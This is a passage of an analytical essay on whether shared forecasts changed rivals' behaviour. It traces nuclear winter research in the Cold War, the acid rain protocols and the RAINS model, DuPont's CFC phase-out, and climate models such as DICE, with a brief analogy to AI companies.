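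American and Soviet scientists met often. The CIA listed 21 gatherings between April 1983 and November 1984 at which Soviet scientists could discuss nuclear winter, including a symposium in Washington and a meeting at the Vatican. A few of the 21 were domestic Soviet events. A television link joined audiences in Washington and Moscow in autumn 1983, and Aleksandrov testified before a congressional subcommittee.

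Sharing data was harder. According to the CIA, the Soviet side did not accept proposals to run American and Soviet models on the same inputs, and higher authorities apparently vetoed joint experiments. American scientists also asked for measurements from pre-1963 Soviet atmospheric nuclear tests, but got none. The most ambitious joint effort therefore took place outside both governments. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, part of an international council of scientific unions, brought together scientists from both blocs for a review published in 1985. They concluded that the climatic effects could do more harm worldwide than the explosions themselves, and that countries outside the war were also in great danger. According to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter*, Turco and Golitsyn reaffirmed these findings in a joint article in 1988, and the United Nations accepted its own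 report without dissent that year.

American and Soviet scientists came fairly close to building a joint forecast of nuclear winter. Their governments received the forecast without helping to build it, and each could treat the other's scientists as advocates.

### A first strike that ruins the striker

Deterrence is usually thought to work because a country that strikes first risks retaliation. Sagan argued that nuclear winter would punish the attacker even if the victim did nothing. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and both also had bomber bases, submarine ports and command centres. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or between 2,200 and 4,500 in all, which is above Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter. Winds might carry the cold to the attacker's own country after ten days.

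If leaders believed this, the forecast could restrain them without the trust that Schelling's model of surprise attack requires for peace. A leader who expects his own strike to destroy his country has reason not to strike, whatever the other side may be planning. Sagan compared the effect to Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine, an imaginary device that would destroy the world in response to an attack. Such a machine deters only people who know it exists, so Sagan wanted political leaders on both sides to understand the forecast.

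Refraining from a first strike is a limited kind of restraint, however. A government that never intends to fire first can believe the whole forecast and still build more warheads, because it thinks they prevent the war. The forecast gives governments a stronger reason not to use nuclear weapons, but in an arms race they are deciding whether to own them.

The forecast of nuclear winter also gives military planners a reason to look for weapons that start fewer fires. Sagan foresaw accurate warheads of one to ten kilotons that would burrow underground before exploding. Several thousand of these might destroy an enemy's missile silos without causing a nuclear winter, which would make them ideal for a first strike. A rival that saw them deployed could conclude that its enemy was preparing to attack. Sagan thought such weapons would be safer only after both sides had cut their larger warheads below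 the threshold for nuclear winter.

Missile defence was another possible response. Sagan replied that even optimists expected 5 to 30% of incoming warheads to get through. In a war that used all 18,000 strategic warheads, that would be between 900 and 5,400 explosions, enough to reach or exceed his threshold. The other side could also build more missiles to replace those it expected to lose.

The forecast could even give an advantage to the side that feared nuclear winter less, as in the game of Chicken that Jervis described. In *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, a RAND Corporation paper, Gertler (1985) warned that the forecast would give the NATO allies another reason to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. As Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) summarise his argument in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, the Soviet Union had stronger conventional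 forces and might attack in the belief that fear of nuclear winter would prevent a nuclear reply from the Americans. Gertler therefore wanted both superpowers to take the danger seriously at the same time.

### What each government concluded

In a December 1984 assessment, the CIA expected no change in Soviet nuclear weapons policy solely because of nuclear winter research. Its analysts reasoned that the evidence was not yet convincing and, more importantly, that Soviet leaders saw no sign that the forecast had affected American weapons programmes. They expected Moscow to keep a large force of heavy missiles and to demand a standard of proof that science probably could not meet, since accepting the forecast would undermine a strategy of massive pre-emptive strikes.

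The CIA admitted that it did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed about nuclear winter. Evgeny Velikhov, the vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who had promoted the research, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The CIA suggested watching Soviet civil defence food stocks. A government that expected months of darkness would have to plan for about a year of survival instead of about 30 days, so a large increase in stocks would be an early sign that Soviet leaders believed the forecast. This was a better test than speeches because storing food costs money.

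The United States did not pass the same test. Weinberger's report gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency's view that changing civil defence would be impractical until the science was more developed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a spokesman admitted that the agency had not studied the long-range implications.

Weinberger accepted that nuclear war might change the climate, but concluded that the existing policies of deterrence, arms control and missile defence remained "fundamentally sound" and argued that they already reduced the danger. Over about twenty years, the United States had cut the number of its warheads by some 30% and their total yield by nearly a factor of four, while improving accuracy. He wanted to continue this trend, possibly with earth-penetrating warheads. He also claimed that even a single layer of missile defence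 might do more to limit the climatic effects than any arms reduction the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

Sagan had feared this response, but it is weak evidence that the forecast led anyone to build cleaner weapons. Weinberger himself stressed that the programmes predated the research, and nuclear winter gave the administration another argument for continuing them.

Some officials were probably less sceptical than they sounded. Malhotra and Jaworek found in declassified documents that people in the Pentagon and NATO publicly played down the research because they saw how much it could affect nuclear policy. NATO also stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, called Weinberger's report "mostly mush". In 1986 the GAO, Congress's auditor, described the theory in *Nuclear Winter* as plausible but very uncertain, and recommended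 that analyses of nuclear war take it into account.

Independent strategists also tended to find support in the forecast for what they already thought. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), found that hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or a purely retaliatory force. A third group of analysts was more flexible. The forecast did not settle the dispute because hawks and doves disagreed mainly about what prevents war, which can't be determined from a climate model.

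### Gorbachev, Reagan and the thaw

The best evidence that the forecast mattered is what the two leaders said. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Ronald Reagan recalled the year without a summer and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do if a single volcano could cause that. According to the National Security Archive (2022), he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, went further. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act.

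By the standard applied to other forecasts, these statements do not prove that the forecast influenced either leader. Gorbachev spoke more than a decade later. Reagan spoke at the time, but a month later his administration told Congress that its policy needed no change. At their 1985 summit in Geneva, the leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but Reagan had already used those words in a 1982 radio address, before the forecast existed.

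Velikhov is the most likely link between nuclear winter research and Soviet policy, because he promoted the research and advised Gorbachev. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) describes how Velikhov and three colleagues worked with American scientists to end the arms race. Their committee first wrote to the Americans because of Reagan's plans for missile defence. Von Hippel mentions nuclear winter only as the subject of television broadcasts in 1983.

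The advisers' influence is easier to trace on other subjects. In July 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. Von Hippel and Velikhov then arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Several Politburo members objected. When Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project continue, Velikhov told him that the Americans had already arrived.

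The missile negotiations also depended on a separate issue, missile defence. Moscow had offered deep cuts only if the United States limited its missile defence programme, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memo urging him to separate the two issues, and Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist, argued publicly that missile defence would fail on its own. Gorbachev agreed to separate them. This meets the requirements for influence fairly well, since Gorbachev changed course and the memo explains why, but the memo concerned missile defence rather than nuclear winter.

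In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated more than 2,600 land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Washington had proposed abolishing the longer-range missiles of this class in 1981, two years before the nuclear winter paper, so the treaty departed much more from Soviet policy than from American. The two governments chose which weapons to eliminate by range, although the weapons' tendency to start fires would have mattered more for the climate.

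The warhead counts also don't show a simple effect of the 1983 nuclear winter forecast. By the Pentagon's later figures, the United States had about 23,300 warheads in 1983 and 23,600 in 1987. By most outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. The steep decline began in the autumn of 1991, when President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew most of their shorter-range weapons as the Soviet Union was falling apart. A treaty that summer had also aimed to cut deployed strategic warheads by about half. By 1992, nearly a decade after the forecast, the American stockpile had fallen to about 13,700. By then, Soviet economic weakness, Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the division of Europe had reduced the reasons for keeping so many weapons.

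Historians who credit the forecast with influence point to less direct effects. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that it influenced the debate in the United States and also resonated in the Soviet Union. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the article, considers its account of Soviet dissidents the most original part. The Soviet authorities had promoted the forecast abroad as an argument against American weapons, but Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group used it against Soviet weapons by publicising the danger in demonstrations. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism".

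Rubinson also counts Gorbachev among the leaders who listened. Knoblauch suggests that the theory may have given him another reason to cut military commitments that a weak economy could hardly afford. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, thought it had little effect on policy. These views are partly compatible, because a forecast can encourage a leader who already wants to disarm without determining which weapons he gives up or when. But if Gorbachev would have disarmed anyway, his remark in 2000 is better evidence of how he understood his choice than of what caused it.

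### The four conditions during the Cold War

The first condition, belief, was only partly met. American officials accepted that the effect was possible but doubted its size. Soviet officials treated it as certain in public, but according to the CIA, Soviet scientists had private doubts. The Defense Nuclear Agency later found that most open Soviet sources still ignored milder projections, including some by Soviet scientists.

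American officials were even less confident that Soviet leaders believed the forecast. Weinberger saw no sign that Moscow regarded the subject as anything but an opportunity for propaganda. He refused to rely on the forecast to deter an attack, because nobody could be confident that Soviet leaders expected the climate to change. The CIA thought Soviet leaders were unmoved partly because American programmes had not changed. Each government could therefore point to the other's behaviour as a reason to ignore the forecast. The televised meetings made it common knowledge that some scientists on both sides were alarmed, but not what the people who controlled the missiles believed. Weinberger did write that any understanding of the danger should be "commonly held by all of the nuclear powers".

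The payoffs favoured restraint in using nuclear weapons much more than restraint in building them. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, at least nine times Sagan's threshold. If one had scrapped 1,000 on its own, it would have had a smaller arsenal, and the 17,000 left between them could still have caused a nuclear winter. A small cut would have done little to reduce the danger, like one more chip in the laboratory games with an uncertain threshold. Only a large joint reduction would have removed the danger, and Sagan called for one of more than 90%.

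The losses might also have been unequal. The CIA noted that prevailing winds could carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union faster than Soviet smoke could reach America, and that Soviet farming might be more vulnerable. This gave Moscow another reason to avoid war, but it could also have led American planners to think the United States would suffer less.

Verification depended on what the two sides wanted to limit. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody could check a promise to spare cities. Sagan pointed out that even if inspectors checked a missile's target coordinates, its owner could change them back to a city within an hour. He still saw some value in a symbolic promise, as long as both sides recognised that burning cities was against their own interests. The inspections that made large cuts possible later in the decade came out of negotiations and experiments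 on other problems. Scientists may have found it easier to arrange those experiments because they had met over nuclear winter, but that is harder to document than the seismometers they used.

### New models and new assessments

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. In 2007 Toon, Alan Robock and others estimated that a hundred Hiroshima-sized explosions could send about five million tons of soot into the upper air and cool the world by a little over 1°C. That is far milder than the original forecast for a superpower war, though close to the cooling that followed Tambora. In the newer models, sunlight heats the soot, which rises into the stratosphere and can stay there for years. A 2019 paper that Robock co-wrote reports that smoke from a real wildfire rose in the same way.

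Malhotra and Jaworek cite estimates that a regional nuclear war could affect more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia up to five billion, mostly in countries that no weapon had struck. Scientists still dispute the smoke estimates, however. In 2018 researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory challenged the forecast for India and Pakistan, mainly over how much soot burning cities would produce, and Robock and his colleagues replied.

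Policy has changed even less than it did in the 1980s. Malhotra and Jaworek found no evident effect of this research on plans for using nuclear weapons, and Johns Hopkins APL (2024) found that government interest had remained low. The US National Academies of Sciences observed in 2023 (as quoted by Energy Skeptic) that the US government had not studied the soot's effects extensively.

The National Academies returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a report that Congress had requested. It traces the effects from explosions and fires through smoke and climate to ecosystems and food, and finds serious gaps in the data and models. Many of the gaps concern how much fuel modern cities contain and how it would burn, which was also the weak point in 1983.

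The United Nations has tried to create a forecast that no single nuclear power controls. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The Secretary-General appointed the panel's members in 2025, and their report is due in 2027.

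## Acid rain and ozone: forecasts that preceded binding agreements

Governments did adopt binding limits to address two dangers slower than nuclear winter. In 1985, governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain agreed to cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain, and they did so again in 1994. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, and six months later the largest manufacturer announced that it would stop making them. In both cases scientists had forecast damage well before anyone signed, but that alone doesn't show that the forecasts caused the agreements.

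### Sulphur that crosses borders

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which forms acid rain or snow that often falls in another country. The acid kills fish and strips nutrients from the soil. The Swedish scientist Svante Odén brought the problem to public attention in a 1967 newspaper article. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that a committee of the OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial countries, at first thought sulphur was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed the committee's mind by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

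Eleven countries then studied the problem together and reported in 1977 that foreign emissions measurably affected the air in every European country. Their modellers produced "blame matrices", tables of how much of each country's sulphur landed in each of the others. A permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, continued the work from centres in Oslo and Moscow. In 1979 countries from both blocs signed a convention on air pollution that set no numerical limits.

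The prevailing wind carries pollution towards the north-east, where many soils are also more sensitive to acid, so Norway suffered far more from British sulphur than Britain did from Norway's. Germany began to act only after 1980, when the scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests. The press often exaggerated the danger, and researchers later struggled to show that acid alone had caused the damage to forests. Even so, Germany and some other Western countries began cutting sulphur emissions almost at once.

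In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23% of Europe's sulphur in 1980, refused. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, negotiators used no integrated model of the problem and chose 30% mainly as a political compromise. In the MIT lecture slides *Case Study*, Selin (2013) sums up the role of science in 1985 as "Little science, but it seemed to work".

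### How RAINS divided up the cuts

The model that negotiators used in 1994 came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna that scientific organisations in both East and West funded. Its researchers began building RAINS in 1983. RAINS is an integrated assessment model, a computer model that joins emissions, environmental effects and costs to compare policies. It works in four steps:

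1. It estimates each country's sulphur emissions from its energy use and pollution controls.
2. It uses weather patterns to calculate where the sulphur lands.
3. It compares the amount landing in each area with the area's critical load, the most acid that an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage.
4. It works out the cost of each possible cut.

Users can enter a policy and see the damage, or enter a limit on damage and get the cheapest set of cuts that meets it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A tenth of A's sulphur and a twentieth of B's land on lakes in country C, which receive 15 units but can absorb only 9. Cutting one unit of emissions costs 1 in A and 2 in B. If both countries cut 40%, the lakes get 9 units, at a cost of 40 to A and 80 to B. If A cuts 60 units and B cuts nothing, the lakes also get 9 units, but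 the total cost falls from 120 to 60.

The cheaper plan halves the total cost, but A now pays 60 instead of 40 to protect another country's lakes. The model can find this plan but doesn't give A a reason to accept it. In *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, Hordijk and Amann (2007), who each led the work on RAINS at different times, similarly write that a convincing forecast of damage is seldom enough, because governments may agree that a policy is worthwhile and still disagree about who should pay.

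### Governments inside the model

Governments supplied the data on their own countries and drew their own maps of critical loads, using a manual that the Netherlands had prepared. IIASA's researchers reviewed the figures with each country separately. Any government that disliked a result could check the data again before settling its negotiating position. Negotiators compared RAINS with two other models. After a few hours' training, an official could query RAINS directly.

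This may be the closest any rivals have come to jointly building a forecast on a subject that mattered to their economies. Hordijk and Amann believe that results from a purely Russian or purely Swedish team would have met with suspicion. No procedure removes all suspicion, though. IIASA consulted more than 100 national experts for a successor model, yet Amann's *Systems analysis for policy decisions* quotes a Dutch politician who compared trusting the European Commission's figures to trusting Robert Mugabe to monitor elephants.

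Before the 1994 agreement, negotiators had planned a uniform cut of 60%. Selin's slides list what the alternatives would cost and achieve.

| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Cost per year (billion Deutschmarks) | Ecosystems protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Uniform 60% cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| Closing 60% of the gap to critical loads | 59% | 26 | 93% |
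| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| Protocol signed in 1994 | 53% | 29 | 90% |

A plan to close the gap to critical loads would have cost 8 billion marks a year less than the uniform cut and protected more land. The governments adopted the idea of targeted cuts but changed the targets, so the protocol cost 3 billion marks more than that plan and protected less land. It still cost less and protected more than the uniform cut. Britain, Poland, Greece and Ireland, which had stayed out in 1985, all signed in 1994, probably in part because each country now had its own target.

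### Whether countries would have cut anyway

All 21 countries that signed the 1985 protocol met its 30% target, cutting emissions by about 48% overall, according to *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad, 1996). Britain refused to sign but still cut its emissions by 37%. Norway had already reached 30% when it signed, and much of its later reduction came from changes such as the closure of unprofitable copper mines. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only after the communist governments and much of the region's industry collapsed around 1990. Wettestad studied Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway and judged that the convention and the 1985 protocol accounted for little of the decline.

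Statistical estimates of the protocols' effects disagree. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 draft) compared 30 European countries and estimated that the 1985 protocol cut emissions by about 3% a year and the 1994 protocol by about 4%. The published version (2011) allowed each country's emissions to follow its own curved trend and found no significant effect from either protocol.

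Isaksen (2018) argues in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* that these curves hide the effect. If a country's emissions start to fall because of a treaty, a flexible curve fitted to the whole period bends down with them, so the analysis attributes none of the fall to the treaty. Isaksen instead compared each country with a weighted average of countries outside the protocol, with weights chosen so that the average matched the country's earlier emissions. The countries that joined the 1985 protocol emitted 23% less than these averages after five years and 22% less after ten. Isaksen left out Germany and the countries hit hardest by the Soviet collapse, so the collapse can't explain the result.

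However, Isaksen counted those years from 1980, so the whole gap appeared before the countries had signed. When she counted from 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and insignificant. She thinks governments began cutting emissions in anticipation, but concedes that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been the most likely to join.

Even if Isaksen's reading is right, RAINS doesn't deserve the credit, because negotiators didn't use it for the 1985 protocol. By then countries shared the blame matrices, a convention that set no emission limits, and alarm about forests. The evidence that the 1994 protocol cut emissions is much thinner. Isaksen's study doesn't cover that protocol, and Aakvik and Tjøtta's estimate for it appeared in a draft but not in the published version. Even the difference between the protocol's 53% cut and the 29% in existing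 plans is a poor guide to its effect, because emissions had already fallen so far by 1993.

RAINS clearly changed the terms of the agreement. Its calculations led negotiators to abandon a uniform cut that they had meant to adopt. This shows that RAINS influenced how they shared the cuts, but not whether they would make them.

### A forecast of ozone loss that kept changing

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out harmful ultraviolet radiation. Because a chlorine atom survives the reaction, it can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

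The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company pledged to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, while urging the government to wait two or three years for the evidence. DuPont and its competitors together paid $3–5 million for academic research on the question, more than a decade before any of them gave up CFCs.

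Meanwhile, American consumers turned against spray cans that contained CFCs, and federal agencies then banned most of them. European governments rejected this approach, and their producers kept selling. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the ban, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma loses out when it shows restraint and its rival doesn't.

Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits beyond spray cans. By 1983 the academy's estimate had fallen to 2 to 4%. The Reagan administration showed little interest in wider regulation, customers would not pay more for substitutes, and DuPont stopped funding research on them.

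In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural causes had produced it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models and assumptions like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in nearly every scenario. They concluded that production should stay at existing levels. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

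European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes, and at first accepted only limits that allowed some growth. Governments nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol required a cut in CFCs of about 50% by the end of the century.

### Three weeks in March 1988

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the campaign paper *Du Pont*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, confirmed the link between chlorine and the Antarctic hole that aircraft measurements had already shown. It also found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's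 only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

The panel mostly reported measured losses. Models had predicted such losses for the distant future. DuPont had reasoned that there was time to wait for better science because the loss would be gradual, but the panel's results removed that argument.

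This case is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the nuclear winter story. DuPont reversed a position that its chairman had put in writing twenty days earlier, after a recommendation based on the panel's findings. A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had already decided in 1986 to move to substitutes, and that the panel only sped this up. Managers also expected the findings to bring stricter rules sooner, and one vice-president warned that competitors would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont didn't act first. An executive at its British rival ICI said it had long been clear that these chemicals would eventually disappear.

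The panel therefore explains when DuPont exited better than why it changed direction. That change, in 1986, also followed a forecast, but one by DuPont's own staff. It is less clear that the panel changed the minds of DuPont's competitors, none of which had a scientist on it. This is the nearest historical case of rival companies reversing course after a joint assessment, but it mainly concerns one company, whose scientist helped make the assessment.

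### Why leaving CFCs was cheap

DuPont's main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, because the loss of the spray-can market had left too many factories competing to sell a commodity. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and expected fewer competitors to be able to make them. Customers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But nobody would buy the more expensive substitutes while CFCs were still available, so producers needed governments to restrict CFCs before they could profit from replacing them.

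These incentives alone can't explain the timing. Profits were already low and DuPont had already identified possible substitutes when it stopped funding research on them. Between 1985 and 1988, the evidence and the political reaction to it changed. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted, and DuPont preferred a treaty to tougher rules that would bind only producers in the United States. But the science alone had not been enough to produce an agreement between 1974 and 1985. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the agreement depended on scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives all favoring it.

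Penalties on countries outside the treaty also helped. The protocol required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, so a country could not expect to take over members' business by staying out. These penalties can't explain DuPont's announcement, which came months before the treaty took effect, but they matter more for governments' decisions. DuPont's earlier support for the treaty had depended on American assurances that its terms would give European producers no advantage.

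An AI company that slows down cannot switch to a more profitable product, unless customers or regulators make safer systems worth more. Its most advanced systems are also its main business, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's.

### What the rivals believed, gained and could check

By 1994 most European governments accepted the forecast of acid damage, and their disputes had moved from whether sulphur was harmful to how best to model the damage. Each could see that the others accepted the forecast, because they had all supplied the data and used the results in the same negotiations. In the ozone case, DuPont accepted a mild version of the danger in 1986 and a severe one in 1988. Producers were less sure what their rivals believed, and European producers at first took DuPont's warning for a commercial manoeuvre. DuPont's public exit was more convincing, because the company was telling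 its own customers to prepare to do without one of its products.

The payoffs differed more between the two cases. Large CFC producers stood to gain from cutting together, though not from cutting alone. Cutting sulphur was clearly worthwhile for countries like Norway, and for Germany once it feared for its forests, but much less so for Britain, whose pollution mostly harmed other countries. The convention offered no money to countries that cut for their neighbours' benefit. It relied on the embarrassment of appearing to lag behind, which may explain why countries would have made so many of the 1980s cuts anyway.

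Verification in both cases was better than anything the superpowers had for nuclear targets. EMEP had about 100 measuring stations in 33 countries, which gave some check on what governments reported. But its calculations relied partly on those same reports, coverage in southern Europe was poor, and the convention's small secretariat did not challenge misleading figures. CFC production was easier to verify because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated it and the industry already had a reliable system for reporting output.

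### Gradual damage and an unexpected hole

Acid rain does gradual damage, and each lake or forest has its own critical load, so nearly every cut in emissions protects something. Negotiators therefore avoided the problem that made the laboratory groups with an uncertain threshold fail, where one more contribution probably made no difference. The forecast ozone loss was also gradual, and DuPont used this as a reason to wait. The Antarctic ozone hole, which worked more as a warning event than as a forecast, was sudden by comparison and frightened the public in a way that a slow decline had not.

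Gradual damage also gives negotiators time to correct their mistakes. The 50% cut agreed in 1987 was too small, but the protocol provided for regular scientific reviews. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000 and to create a fund to help developing countries do so. The United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995, after DuPont had urged the EPA to go faster. Rivals who face a single sudden disaster may have no chance to strengthen a weak first agreement.

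## Climate models and the climate negotiations

Like acid rain, climate change does mostly gradual damage that crosses borders. But cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than cutting sulphur, and carbon dioxide emitted anywhere warms the whole planet. Nearly every government has approved the same summary of the danger and agreed on a limit to warming, yet the cuts they have promised are too small to keep warming within that limit.

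### How DICE sets a price on warming

Negotiators used RAINS to find the cheapest way to meet a limit on damage. Economists use DICE, the best-known integrated assessment model of climate change, to work out how strict the limit should be. William Nordhaus of Yale University developed it around 1990 and shared a Nobel prize in 2018 for this work. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, which works in five steps:

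1. The world economy produces output from labour and capital, with technology that improves over time.
2. Each unit of output releases greenhouse gases. A policy cuts these emissions by a chosen percentage, and each further cut costs more than the last.
3. The gases build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet after a delay.
4. Warming destroys a share of output that grows with the square of the temperature rise: 3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C.
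5. The model adds up human well-being over the coming centuries, gives later years less weight, and searches for the path of cuts that makes the total largest.

The weight on later years depends on the discount rate, which starts at about 4.5% a year and declines over time. The table compares four policies, with cuts measured relative to a world with no climate policy.

| Policy | Cut in 2050 | Cut in 2100 | Output lost to warming in 2100 | Gain over current policies |
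|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 10% | 22% | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended after 2030 | 27% | 57% | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Best balance of cost and damage | 39% | 84% | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Warming kept below 2°C | 55% | 99% | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

In DICE, the policy that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming allows 2.6°C of warming by 2100, so a government that accepted every number in the model could use them to argue against the 2°C limit it has officially endorsed.

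### One changed number

That argument depends on a few inputs, including the discount rate. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now. Avoiding that damage is worth $138 today at a discount rate of 2%, but less than $8 at 5%.

Economists call the discounted total damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide the social cost of carbon. In the best policy, countries cut emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than this. In DICE, the cost of avoiding another tonne in 2050 rises as cuts deepen, reaching $515 for the last tonne. The best cut, as a share of emissions, is roughly (*P*/515)<sup>0.625</sup>, where *P* is the social cost of carbon in that year. Putting Barrage and Nordhaus's figures for *P* into this formula gives the following cuts.

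| Assumption | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2050 | Approximate best cut in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $125 | 40% |
| Discount rate of 5% | $74 | 30% |
| Discount rate of 2% | $302 | 70% |
| Damage of 9% of output at 3°C, instead of 3.1% | $281 | 70% |

The lower discount rate and the higher damage estimate each make the 2°C limit worthwhile, and economists defend both. Adding a harm that DICE omits can change the best policy even more. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds deaths caused by changing temperatures to an earlier version of DICE and leaves the other assumptions alone. The best policy then changes from gradual cuts starting in 2050 to ending emissions by 2050.

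### What each region would do alone

DICE treats the world as a single decision-maker. In 1996, Nordhaus and Zili Yang published RICE, a version that divides the world into regions. They compared the policy that is best for the world with the outcome when each region does what is best for itself, given what the others do. Emissions fell far more under the joint policy. They also found that rich countries might be the main losers from cooperation.

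The DICE figures show why countries acting alone would cut emissions so little. Under current policies, a tonne emitted in 2050 does $175 of damage. In a world of ten identical regions, the region that emits it would suffer $17.50 of that. A self-interested region would therefore stop cutting when avoiding the next tonne would cost more than $17.50. On the cost curve, that is a cut of about 12%, while the best cut for all the regions together is 39%. A country that suffers only 1% of the damage would cut about 3%.

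All ten regions can accept the model completely and still leave the cuts to others, because anyone who understands it can work out how much a region saves by doing so. The model therefore precisely describes a prisoner's dilemma.

The United States has used this narrower calculation. Under President Obama, officials counted damage worldwide and put the social cost of carbon at more than $40 a tonne. In 2017 the first Trump administration ran the same models, including DICE, but counted only damage inside the United States and gave more prominence to a high discount rate, which lowered the estimate to between $1 and $7. By 2022 the official figure was back up to $51, and *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated the cost at $185, with a plausible range of $44 to $413.

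The same kind of model can also help design a solution. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus found that without penalties, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable. A small tariff on imports from countries outside the group was enough to sustain a large coalition that made deep cuts. Trade restrictions in the ozone treaty had a similar purpose.

### Arbitrary inputs and catastrophic tails

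The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that integrated assessment models are "close to useless" for policy analysis. He wrote that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, have no theory or data behind their damage functions, and can say nothing about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important question. He also thought the models made modellers' guesses look scientific.

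Barrage and Nordhaus concede part of this. Their damage figure of 3.1% at 3°C combines 1.6% from published studies, 1% for tipping points and a "judgmental adjustment" of 0.5% for everything missing. They warn against using their damage function above 4°C. But they defend simple models as a clear way to study the trade-off between present and future consumption, and point out that different models give similar social costs of carbon when they use the same discount rate. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because modellers often rely on the same damage studies. Pindyck later proposed asking experts directly about the likelihood and cost of extreme outcomes, which makes the guesswork more visible but doesn't remove it.

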